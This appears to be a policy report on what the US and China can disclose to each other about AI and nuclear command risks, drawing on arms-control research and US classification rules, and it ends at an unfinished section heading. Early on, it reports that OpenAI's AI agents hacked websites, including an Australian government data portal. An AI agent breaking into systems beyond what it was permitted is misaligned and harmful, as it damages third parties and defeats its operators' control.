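# What the United States and China can tell each other about AI and nuclear risks, and what they keep secret

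## The two governments, the subjects and the talks so far

The United States and China have the world's two largest AI industries. Both have nuclear weapons, and both are building AI into their armed forces. Since 2024 their governments have talked, with long gaps, about the risks of AI. For instance, a faulty system could raise a false alarm during a nuclear crisis, or a commercial AI model could help an amateur build a biological weapon.

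In these talks, each government wants to know that the other's systems are safe, but keeps most of the proof for its own systems secret. For example, an American official could best convince Beijing that no software can start a nuclear launch by explaining how a launch order travels, but a Chinese planner could use that explanation to work out how to cut the order off.

Commercial AI raises a milder version of the difficulty. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online on their own) had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if such agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure. Sharing the agents'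 logs and instructions would probably help, but it would also reveal to a rival a good deal about how the company builds and runs its agents.

### Three subjects, and who holds the facts

The first subject is nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), meaning the people, procedures, sensors and communication links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and transmit orders. NC3 includes both the satellite that spots the heat of a rising missile and the officer who judges whether the alarm is real. In the United States, the Pentagon and Strategic Command, which is in charge of nuclear forces, hold the information about NC3, while the Department of Energy is responsible for warhead design. In China, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) holds this information, along with the Central Military Commission, the body under Xi Jinping that commands the PLA.

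Other military AI is a broader and vaguer subject. It includes drones that pick out targets, software that helps headquarters plan operations, and tools for attacking computer networks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the PLA has tried to use AI to speed up its decisions and act faster than its adversaries. The armed forces hold the facts about these systems too, but they share them with many contractors.

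The third subject is the testing of commercial frontier models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the newest model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves in dangerous ways. For example, testers might give it a practice computer network and see whether it can break in unaided. Companies know the most about this subject, and neither government automatically learns everything its own companies know. American developers give a testing centre in the Commerce Department access to some models under voluntary agreements. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and requires a security assessment before many public AI services can launch.

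The subjects are best kept apart because a fact that is harmless in one can be dangerous in another, and because different people have the authority to release the facts in each. But the subjects overlap. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so a test result for a commercial model may also describe a model that soldiers use.

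A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a notice or a hotline, that makes rivals less likely to misread each other without limiting their weapons. China took such a step in September 2024, when it told the United States in advance that it would fire an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. Verification is more demanding. It means using evidence to check that a state's statement is true or that it is keeping an agreement. American inspectors used to do this at Russian missile bases by counting the warheads on a missile they had picked. The United States and China have nothing comparable for AI or for their nuclear forces.

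In a Track II dialogue, non-official experts from both countries meet, often with their governments' knowledge. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one on AI and national security since 2019. Participants can try out ideas that no official could yet propose, but they can't commit anyone to them.

### Who does the talking

In 2026 the officials in charge of the AI dialogue were trade negotiators, not people from the armed forces or the AI companies. The Taiwanese news site udn, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, names US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng as the chairs of the first session. They also lead the economic and trade consultations that grew out of the 2025 tariff war.

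This was probably for convenience, since the trade channel already met regularly and had the leaders' attention. The channel suits the third subject reasonably well. Bessent's agenda, in a speech covered by Reuters in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), was to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. A Treasury official can arrange a conversation about testing, but he can't release facts about nuclear command and would need the Pentagon's help to answer a serious question about it.

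At the September summit, the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications and crisis prevention between their armed forces, according to the Chinese statement described in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). The one-page statement gave few details, and the article does not link the memorandum to AI.

### The two arsenals

China has never published the size of its nuclear arsenal, and the United States has published its own only in some years, so the usual figures are outside estimates. The table gives estimates for January 2025 from the 2025 *Yearbook* of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). It includes Russia because Russia joined the United States and China at the Shenzhen summit in November 2026.

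| Country | Warheads in the military stockpile | Retired warheads awaiting dismantlement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 1,477 | 5,177 |
| Russia | 4,309 | 1,150 | 5,459 |
| China | 600 | none counted | 600 |

The Chinese figure is almost certainly too low for the end of 2026. SIPRI estimated that China had been adding about 100 warheads a year since 2023. In its December 2025 report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon put the stockpile in the low 600s through 2024. It noted that production was slower than in earlier years but still expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The two sources agree on the size of the stockpile but differ somewhat on how fast it is growing.

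By SIPRI's estimates, the American nuclear stockpile is about six times the size of China's. China has consistently refused to join three-way arms reduction talks with the United States and Russia, mainly on the ground that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

### From Geneva to Washington, 2024 to September 2026

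The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them in California the previous November. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese one. The two sides issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American technology restrictions. No second round took place before Biden left office.

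Nuclear talks went worse. American and Chinese officials met in Washington in November 2023 for their first arms control consultations in about five years. On 17 July 2024 China's foreign ministry announced that it had suspended discussion of a further round, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing was willing to drop talks on nuclear risk over a separate dispute, and it could do the same with a new exchange. Even so, in November 2024 Biden and Xi jointly pledged that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

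New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. China was never a party to it, but the treaty's inspections were the main working example of nuclear verification between rivals. The inspections had already stopped in 2020, and the treaty's expiry removed the legal basis for restarting them.

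Donald Trump and Xi then met three times in seven months, first in Beijing in May 2026. According to Reuters, that meeting and the one in September led to trade measures such as a "Board of Trade" to settle mutual tariff cuts.

The AI dialogue began in September, days before the leaders met again. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, reported on 21 September that the trade teams had discussed AI. Three days later, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called this the two sides' first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva more than two years earlier, but with different people.

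Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two sides agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the "next round" in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. "Next round" suggests that Beijing counts the session at the trade talks as the first. Foreign Minister Wang Yi added that the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

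The White House described much the same outcome in different words. It used the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" or SI, and said that the two leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text kept "AI". To most researchers, "superintelligence" means a system far more capable than any human, so a drafter should define the scope in plain terms before anything else.

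### Shenzhen, November 2026

The third meeting took place on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed guardrails were good. In September he had been reluctant to add any because he feared losing the American lead.

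Bessent gave the fullest American account, on television the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he described an understanding on human involvement in military decisions. VOA points out that this understanding appears in no written statement released after the talks. Bessent also spoke of detailed discussions on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, according to Report's *Trump and Xi agree to restrict AI use in military operations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China promised greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" in its readout. The same article found no major breakthrough.

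On the same day, Trump and Xi met Vladimir Putin, and the three issued a China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace. The first three of its four points deal with reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials before international courts. The fourth, on nuclear weapons, consists of two sentences in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). The leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons".

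The first sentence repeats a formula that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used in 1985 and that all three countries, together with Britain and France, had endorsed in January 2022. The promise of a dialogue is more interesting, because China had suspended its arms control consultations with the United States two years earlier and its president was now endorsing nuclear talks of some kind.

Still, the declaration promises little. The leaders set no date for the talks and named no officials to conduct them, though Wang Yi said that the three countries would keep coordinating at working level. They left out any negotiation on reducing arsenals, which Trump has wanted since his first term. They gave no warhead numbers and did not mention nuclear command or AI, so the declaration does not add Russia to the 2024 pledge on human control. Putin said afterwards that it set no ambitious goals and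 that nobody would be forced to comply. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, told The Korea Times that the reaffirmation was positive, but that "We need much more than rhetoric."

### The missing November round

The two governments had promised an AI session in November, separate from the leaders' meeting. Bessent confirmed on 10 November that preparations had begun, and udn then gave the date as 27 November. It said the two teams had been settling the agenda and the list of participants, both online and in person, within the trade mechanism.

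There is no known public report that this session took place. It may have been held without publicity or postponed. Officials may instead have counted the Shenzhen summit as the November exchange, but this looks unlikely because a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), from 24 November, five days after the leaders met, still describes the next dialogue as set for that month. Until one of the governments publishes an account, it is safest to count only one confirmed session of the 2026 dialogue, in September.

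A dispute over chips gave the two governments a plausible reason for delay. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent remotely. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and the trade truce expires in January. Since the same negotiators handle tariffs and the AI dialogue, an escalation in the chip dispute can interrupt the AI talks, much as the dispute over Taiwan interrupted the arms control consultations in 2024. No source says that this happened in November.

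The next scheduled event is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Trump says Xi will attend, according to aif.ru's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov will lead the Russian delegation, so a second meeting of the three presidents is unlikely there.

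## When a disclosure reassures and when it exposes

Any fact that one government gives the other can both reassure the rival, by lowering its fear or suspicion, and expose the government that shared it, by helping the rival attack or catch up. Political scientists developed a theory of the tension between these effects to explain arms treaties, but most of it also applies to a notice or a briefing about AI.

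### What a rival needs to see, and what else it sees

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) examine why rivals seldom agree to limit their arms, even though limits could often give them the same balance of power for less money than an arms race. A state can remove its rival's fear of cheating, the usual explanation for this, by letting inspectors in, so Coe and Vaynman ask why states so often refuse.

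Their model has two states, one that might arm in secret and one that monitors it. In each round, the monitor offers a settlement of their disputes. The other state chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, and then whether to invest in new weapons. If it stays closed, the monitor can rely only on its own spies and satellites. If it opens up, the monitor is more likely to catch any cheating, but may also learn things that would help it in a war.

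For a deal to hold, the monitor must be likely enough to catch cheating that cheating doesn't pay. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that one round of secret work produces the weapon, G is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than under punishment, k is the cost of the work, and δ discounts the future. The left-hand side is the expected penalty. S is the value the deal creates for the two states together, and the most the monitor can offer as a reward and then take away. The cheater loses S if the weapon appears, or if the work fails but the monitor detects it, which happens with probability τ.

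In an invented example with no discounting, λ is 0.1, G is 100, k is 1 and S is 20. The expected gain from cheating is then 10 − 1 = 9, and the expected penalty is 2 + 18τ. Cheating stops being worthwhile once τ, the monitor's chance of detecting it, reaches about 39%.

Coe and Vaynman's security requirement is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitor would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. Suppose that in the same example any arrangement with more than a 30% chance of detection would also reveal enough targets to make an attack attractive. Reassurance requires a 39% chance, so no level of monitoring would work. In general, no deal is possible when the monitor's own intelligence can't meet the transparency requirement and any inspections good enough to meet it would violate the security requirement.

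In the model, a deal would always be possible if monitoring revealed only whether each side was complying, however strong the temptation to cheat. The obstacle is the other information that monitoring reveals, so it is often worth redesigning a disclosure to remove that information before giving up.

A state may also refuse to open up when it has nothing to hide. In the online appendix, Coe and Vaynman note that the closed state in their model stays closed so that its rival can't exploit what it would see, not to conceal its arming, which both sides already know about. A refusal by China or the United States to describe its command system is therefore weak evidence that the system is unsafe.

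Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that a government has already released every fact whose release would help it. That is probably untrue of a bureaucracy in which secrecy is the default, so a government may well have facts about AI safety that it could release with little harm but that nobody has thought of releasing.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was supposed to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It had suspended the programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence couldn't confirm the suspension on its own, because Iraq had a long record of hiding such work. Inspectors would have had to go nearly everywhere, including Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work.

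But Saddam also lived in the palaces, and the United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The Iraqi office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled Saddam's personal security, so interviews about the weapons would have revealed how to reach him. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at sites tied to Saddam's security. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

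The most damaging thing an inspector learns may be unrelated to weapons. An American who came to see how a Chinese command post uses AI would also see who works there and how they communicate. Coe and Vaynman also argue that the Iraq war would not have happened without this problem. That claim is harder to accept, because a government already trying to remove Saddam might have found another reason to do it.

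Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so other countries could keep count through spies and newspapers, without inspections. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and conscription let an army expand quickly, so limits on either would have required inspections. Britain refused inspections because they would have revealed how dangerously low its stocks of war material had run, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

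Britain was worried about an ally as well as its enemies. It had guaranteed France's security against Germany, and inspections would have shown France how weak that guarantee was. An American official who briefs Beijing on the weak points of a warning system should likewise consider how Japan or South Korea would react to the briefing. The warship example is more encouraging, because confirming a fact that the rival can already see carries very little risk.

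Coe and Vaynman's Cold War evidence comes from two pairs of negotiations. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, verified by extensive inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. The SALT I agreement of 1972 limited similar weapons without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute that agreement to spy satellites, which by then let each side count the other's missile silos.

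The other pair concerns intermediate-range missiles, which were on mobile launchers and could evade satellites by moving at night. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either. In the second round, from 1985, the Americans asked for access to only one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing anything about the design of the others. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. The two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

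For a present-day official, INF is the most useful of these cases because negotiators reduced part of the exposure by redesigning the inspections, and another part had never been as large as the Soviet military claimed. The episode is also a warning about offers made for show. According to the appendix, the United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would have considered unsafe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse, leaving Washington with the moral high ground.

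The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the problem is clearly common. Whether it decided each negotiation is less clear, because records of internal Soviet discussions are scarce and Vaynman later offered another good explanation for at least one case.

### Why AI is a hard case

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two measures to identify which technologies make the problem worst. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on the physical object, how people develop it, where they deploy it, and how fast they could convert it between the two. Integration is how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. If a technology is widespread, an inspector who examines one use also learns about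 many others.

Vaynman and Volpe scored 24 weapons technologies on both measures. Some changed category over time, which gave 29 cases.

| Military and civilian uses | Spread | Cases | Example | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | Long-range ballistic missiles since 1970 | Agreements with various kinds of monitoring |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | Production of nuclear material | Some agreements, with close inspection or a narrow scope |
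| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | Warships, aircraft | Many agreements, relying on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones | Almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe give the other explanation of SALT I, arguing that nuclear missiles had become easier to identify, apart from any improvement in satellites. By the late 1960s the superpowers were putting these missiles in underground silos, while space rockets still flew from large, well-known launch sites. Better satellites and the move to silos probably both helped.

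They call the bottom row of the table a "dead zone". The US-Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979 are an example. Soviet negotiators wanted an agreement to cover the American Space Shuttle, since a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans replied that they wouldn't use the Shuttle as a weapon, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. Inspections could have settled the matter in principle, but in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information disclosed by inspections could create an unacceptable risk.

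Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to present the same problem. A military AI system looks much like a civilian one from the outside, so telling them apart would require access to their inner workings. Neither government would want to give that access, because the same techniques are used in so many weapons and products. Coe and Vaynman's theory supports this conclusion, because software is small, quick to copy and easy to hide.

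This forecast is an extrapolation, because AI is not among the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe also left out technologies that only improve other weapons, as much military AI does. Other analysts disagree in both directions. The Center for a New American Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* argues that control will be difficult but may be possible in some cases. NIPP, an American defence think tank, considers it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap.

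The forecast also concerns limits on weapons, but most of what Washington and Beijing might tell each other about AI involves no limit. For example, a test of whether a frontier model can help an amateur make a pathogen is informative whether or not soldiers also use the model. Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules about behaviour as an alternative to limits on capabilities, since a rival can judge behaviour by its effects. The 2024 pledge that humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons is roughly a rule of this kind. They acknowledge that a breach of such a rule may show only after the damage is done.

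The three subjects of the AI talks differ in how much a disclosure about one reveals about everything else. Nuclear command has a narrow purpose, which should limit what a disclosure reveals, although some of its satellites and communication links also serve conventional forces. Other military AI fits the dead zone best. Commercial models are widely used, but their developers already publish a good deal about testing, and the tests can take place away from military sites. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took advantage of a similar difference by allowing close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

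Exchanging the same kinds of facts may also be a bigger concession for Beijing than for Washington. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to expose a state more if it controls the press and keeps the relevant work in military hands, because more of what an inspector sees will be new to the other side. China is closer to that description than the United States.

### Five levels of detail

Governments can usually disclose some of what they know and keep the rest secret. The table sorts disclosures into five levels, from most general to most specific. The example is an invented program that helps officers judge whether a missile alarm is real.

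| Level of detail | What the discloser might say |
|---|---|
| Policy | A person, never the program, decides whether an alarm is real. |
| Procedure | Two officers must confirm an alarm using separate sensors. |
| Test method | Engineers replay old false alarms and check how the program rates them. |
| Test result | The program recognised 97 of 100 false alarms. |
| Design | The code, the sensors it relies on and the settings that trigger an alarm. |

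The ordering is this reference's own, and neither government uses it. It is based on a rough tendency for more specific facts to be more useful to an attacker. Such facts also tend to be more convincing, because a government can easily state a policy it doesn't follow, while a false test result takes more work to invent and gives the rival more to check. The sensible starting point is therefore the most general disclosure that would change the rival's mind.

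The ordering can be wrong. Disclosing a policy of never acting on an alarm unless two kinds of sensor agree tells an attacker that blinding one kind will delay the response. Disclosing a test method shows which failures the engineers worry about, which may reveal more than saying only that the program passed. At the other end of the table, disclosing the design of a model that its developer has already published reveals nothing new. Officials can use the level as a starting point, but they still need to assess each fact separately.

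In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) warns that technology that improves monitoring doesn't always make arms control easier, because the same information can serve espionage. One factor she examines is whether a state can demonstrate control over what it reveals. AI may make that control harder to keep, since software that sifts large amounts of data could infer something sensitive from several disclosures that each reveal little.

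### Putting numbers on a notice

An official can judge a particular disclosure by answering these questions in order:

1. What does the rival fear or misread at present, and would this fact change its mind?
2. How much of the fact can the rival already find out for itself?
3. What else could it work out from the fact, given what it already knows?
4. What could it do with that knowledge, and how much harm would follow?
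5. Would a vaguer version reassure nearly as well?

In 1951, the CIA assessed a possible census of American and Soviet forces, comparing field by field which side would gain more. Its analysts expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research. They expected the United States to gain more from incidental glimpses of Soviet life and equipment, because Soviet society was closed.

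Suppose a country plans to move its military command network to new software over a weekend. Its rival will pick up a burst of unusual radio traffic and might mistake it for preparations to attack. Advance notice would make that mistake less likely, but it would also reveal when the network is weakest.

Suppose the notice cuts the chance of a fatal misreading from 2% to 0.5%, and such a misreading would mean a loss of 1,000. The notice then reduces the expected loss by 1.5% of 1,000, or 15. Suppose it also raises the chance of a successful enemy strike by one percentage point, and the strike would mean a loss of 500. That adds 1% of 500, or 5, to the expected loss. Overall, the notice reduces the expected loss by 10, so the country should give it.

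If the notice instead raised the chance of a successful strike by four percentage points, the harm from exposure would be 20, which would outweigh the gain. The country should withhold the notice or make it less specific, for instance by announcing work on the network "this month" without naming the weekend. If the vaguer notice cut the chance of a misreading only to 1%, the gain would still be 10. If it raised the chance of a successful strike by half a percentage point, the harm would be 2.5, so the vaguer notice would be better than silence.

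Nobody knows these probabilities, so officials can't justify reporting them to a decimal place. The arithmetic is mainly useful for finding the assumption on which the decision depends. Here, the notice breaks even if it raises the chance of a successful strike by three percentage points. Security officers who think the true increase is below one point can move on to whether the rival would believe the notice. If doubt halved the reassurance to 7.5, the break-even point would fall to 1.5 percentage points.

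The sum also leaves out the link between reassurance and exposure, which aren't really separate because a calmer rival is less likely to strike at all. It also leaves out that a government can't take back a fact it has disclosed, though it can still release one it has withheld. That is a reason to start with the vaguer version and add detail if the rival responds well.

### Politics, eagerness and ambiguity

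In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that political uncertainty also affects whether rivals agree and how closely they monitor each other. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. In her account, agreements become more likely when domestic upheaval in a rival state, such as a new leader or public unrest, makes its intentions harder to read.

She describes two ways that growing uncertainty can lead states to a formal agreement. In the first, states that have been getting along without one become less sure of each other and hedge by writing down their understanding and exchanging a little information. In the second, states expect cheating and would normally sign nothing. But if one goes from being 90% sure that its rival would cheat to being much less sure, a deal may become worth the risk, though only with intensive monitoring.

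The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is one of Vaynman's main cases. At a meeting with Ronald Reagan in September 1987, his advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Soviet advisers had been studying Reagan's troubles, including Iran–Contra and his party's losses in the 1986 midterm elections. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped bring about the treaty.

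Coe and Vaynman had attributed the same treaty to safer inspections and less concern about their risks. The two accounts are compatible, because doubt about a rival's intentions may prompt a government to look for safer inspections. But the treaty alone can't show which mattered more.

The book's argument is only partly encouraging for the United States and China. A change of leadership or a political shock in either country could be a good moment to propose an exchange, even if nobody yet knows what the change means. But the two countries expect the worst of each other, so by Vaynman's logic they would want intensive monitoring, which AI makes dangerous to allow. Modest notices that need little checking look more realistic than a monitored agreement.

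Judgements about secrecy can change too. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, recall that joint American and Soviet experiments led both sides to revise their views of what instruments could detect in a nuclear test. Egel and Vaynman also caution that more transparency is not always better, because domestic pressure for more openness than an agreement needs can cause the agreement to fail.

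Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that the balance between inspection and security matters only once both governments want a deal, and that a government that looks too eager invites the other to demand concessions. He suggests that the more Americans stress the importance of a hotline, the more useful it becomes for China to leave a call unanswered as a sign of resolve. Beijing's suspension of nuclear talks in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan fits this pattern. One defence is to prefer disclosures that are worth making even if the other side gives nothing in return, like the one-point notice in the example.

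A rival may also value uncertainty. Weisiger notes that a crisis in Ukraine might persuade Russian officials that American doubts about Russia's arsenal are an advantage. Many people similarly say that Saddam kept others unsure about his weapons to deter Iran. Coe and Vaynman reject this, citing the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for it and plenty against it. But their own British case shows that uncertainty can be valuable, because the Admiralty could accept low stocks only as long as other countries didn't know about them. China makes a related argument about its smaller nuclear force.

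Lost ambiguity is therefore a drawback of disclosure, but it matters more for some disclosures than for others. Doubt about how many missiles a country has, or where they are, may well deter an attack, but doubt about whether its warning software works properly is much less useful because it gives a frightened rival a reason to strike first.

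## What American rules keep secret

American officials need permission to disclose information, even when they judge that disclosure would do more good than harm. Who can give permission depends on the subject, who holds the information and who will hear it. Congress controls most information about nuclear weapons by statute, and presidents control other government secrets by executive order. Other rules cover meetings with the Chinese military, technical advice to foreigners and information that belongs to companies.

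### Restricted Data

Restricted Data is the legal category for nuclear weapons information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart A—Introduction* defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to generate energy. The definition excludes data the government has released or moved to another category. Congress created Restricted Data in 1946, continuing the strict secrecy of the wartime project that built the first atomic bombs, according to *Security Classification of Information*.

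The Department of Energy presumes that new information within the definition of Restricted Data is secret until the director of its classification office reviews it. If a government engineer discovers a way to bypass the lock on a warhead, the discovery is secret at once, even if nobody has written it down. Other information normally becomes secret only when an official decides that it is.

In that review, the director considers whether experts already know the information, whether it would help an enemy develop countermeasures, and whether the public would benefit from it. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director can't classify it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart C—Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* also sets some presumptions. Weaknesses that would let someone sabotage a weapon or use it without authority are presumed secret. The general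 effects of nuclear explosions are presumed open, as is the fact that a weapon has certain safety features, such as explosives that resist going off in an accident.

Different rules apply to private work. Only the energy secretary or the deputy secretary can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and the Energy Department must then publish a notice of the decision. This rule could apply if an AI company tested whether its model could help design a nuclear weapon and the model gave a good answer.

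Despite its name, Formerly Restricted Data is also secret. The Energy Department and the Pentagon can jointly move information into this category if it mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons, as the size of the stockpile does. The armed forces can then protect it much like their other secrets. But under the U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission*, they can't give it to another country without a special agreement.

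The U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data* sets out what such agreements may cover. Only countries that contribute substantially to mutual defence can receive weapon designs or data for joint war planning, which rules out China. A more promising provision, from 1994, allows the government to share data needed to account for nuclear weapons and their materials, to verify a treaty, or to set international standards for classifying nuclear data. The president must find that sharing the data would promote the security interests of both countries without unreasonable risk.

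These purposes do not include reassurance about AI, and the United States and China have no nuclear arms treaty to verify. An official should therefore plan to reassure Beijing without using Restricted Data.

Congress has previously changed the law to accommodate talks with a rival. In 1992 it allowed the president to publish Restricted Data on the American stockpile if Russia and other former Soviet republics agreed to do the same. It repealed that clause in the 1994 act that created the broader provision.

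### Secrets under executive order

Most other government secrets come under the White House's *Executive Order 13526 Classified National Security Information* (2009). The order was still in force in August 2026, when ISOO (2026), the office that oversees classification, issued guidance under it. Only an official with the right authority may classify information, and that official must be able to describe the damage that its release could cause. If there is significant doubt about whether to classify it, the official must leave it unclassified.

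| | Restricted Data | Executive-order secrets |
|---|---|---|
| How information becomes secret | By falling within the legal definition, subject to review | An authorised official classifies it |
| How long it stays secret | No automatic end | Usually up to 10 or 25 years, with some exceptions |
| Who can release it | The Energy Department, jointly with the Pentagon if it mainly concerns military use | Usually the official who classified it, a successor or a supervisor |
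| How another government can receive it | An agreement under the Atomic Energy Act | The foreign disclosure process |

Information about NC3 can fall under either classification system. A way to bypass a warhead's lock is presumed to be Restricted Data, while the software on an early-warning satellite is more likely to be classified under the executive order because it concerns a sensor, not a weapon. An official who wants to describe a complete warning and launch process may therefore need clearance under both systems.

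Officials may also classify a collection of harmless facts if together they reveal something sensitive. For example, an official might want to give Beijing a list of maintenance dates, contractors and software suppliers for a command network. Each item might already be public, but the list could show an attacker where and when to strike.

The order forbids officials from classifying information to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. In the 1980s, Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were objecting to missile inspections for much the same reasons. An American official who meets unexplained resistance to sharing information can formally challenge its classification, but the challenge may take longer than a diplomatic meeting allows.

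The order also protects what Beijing says in confidence. Officials must presume that disclosing it without authorisation would damage national security, and must protect it at least as strictly as the Chinese government requires. That should make it easier for China to speak frankly. It also means the American side should settle in advance what it may tell allies and the public about the talks.

### Who may tell China

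The Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992) allows officials to share military secrets only when there is a "clearly defined benefit to the United States". The part of the Pentagon that produced the information must normally approve. It can approve sharing only up to the level of secrecy that the National Disclosure Policy, the government-wide rulebook, allows for the receiving country.

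AcqNotes, a reference site for people who work on Pentagon procurement, lists four basic criteria:

- The disclosure must fit American foreign policy and security objectives.
- The foreign government must promise to protect the information.
- The benefit to the United States must be at least equal to the value of the information.
- The disclosure must contain only what its purpose requires.

Weighing the benefit of a disclosure against the value of the information is roughly the same as weighing reassurance against exposure. But the promise to protect the information makes little sense when the recipient is the government the Pentagon is protecting it from. The rulebook sets disclosure levels for countries that regularly exchange military secrets with the United States, and China is almost certainly not one of them. If it isn't, a disclosure to China would need an exception from the defence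 secretary, the deputy secretary or the committee that acts for them.

Declassifying a fact or writing a statement without secrets is usually easier. An unclassified statement may still need review, because the government also controls some sensitive unclassified information.

Officials need approval before they propose anything that could lead to the disclosure of a military secret. An American negotiator can't offer Beijing a briefing on warning software and ask the Pentagon only after Beijing accepts. The Marine Corps Association's *Foreign Disclosure* advises planners to involve their foreign disclosure officer, the specialist who handles these approvals, as soon as someone mentions foreign nationals. The same advice would suit the Treasury officials who run the AI dialogue, since they would be sharing other departments' information.

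The rules are a little more flexible in emergencies. Under the executive order, an agency head may disclose secrets to people who are not normally eligible to receive them if this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life. The provision does not mention foreign officials, so government lawyers should decide before a crisis whether it could cover a warning to Beijing. The Pentagon's shortcut for wartime commanders applies only to allied forces.

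### Military exchanges and section 1201

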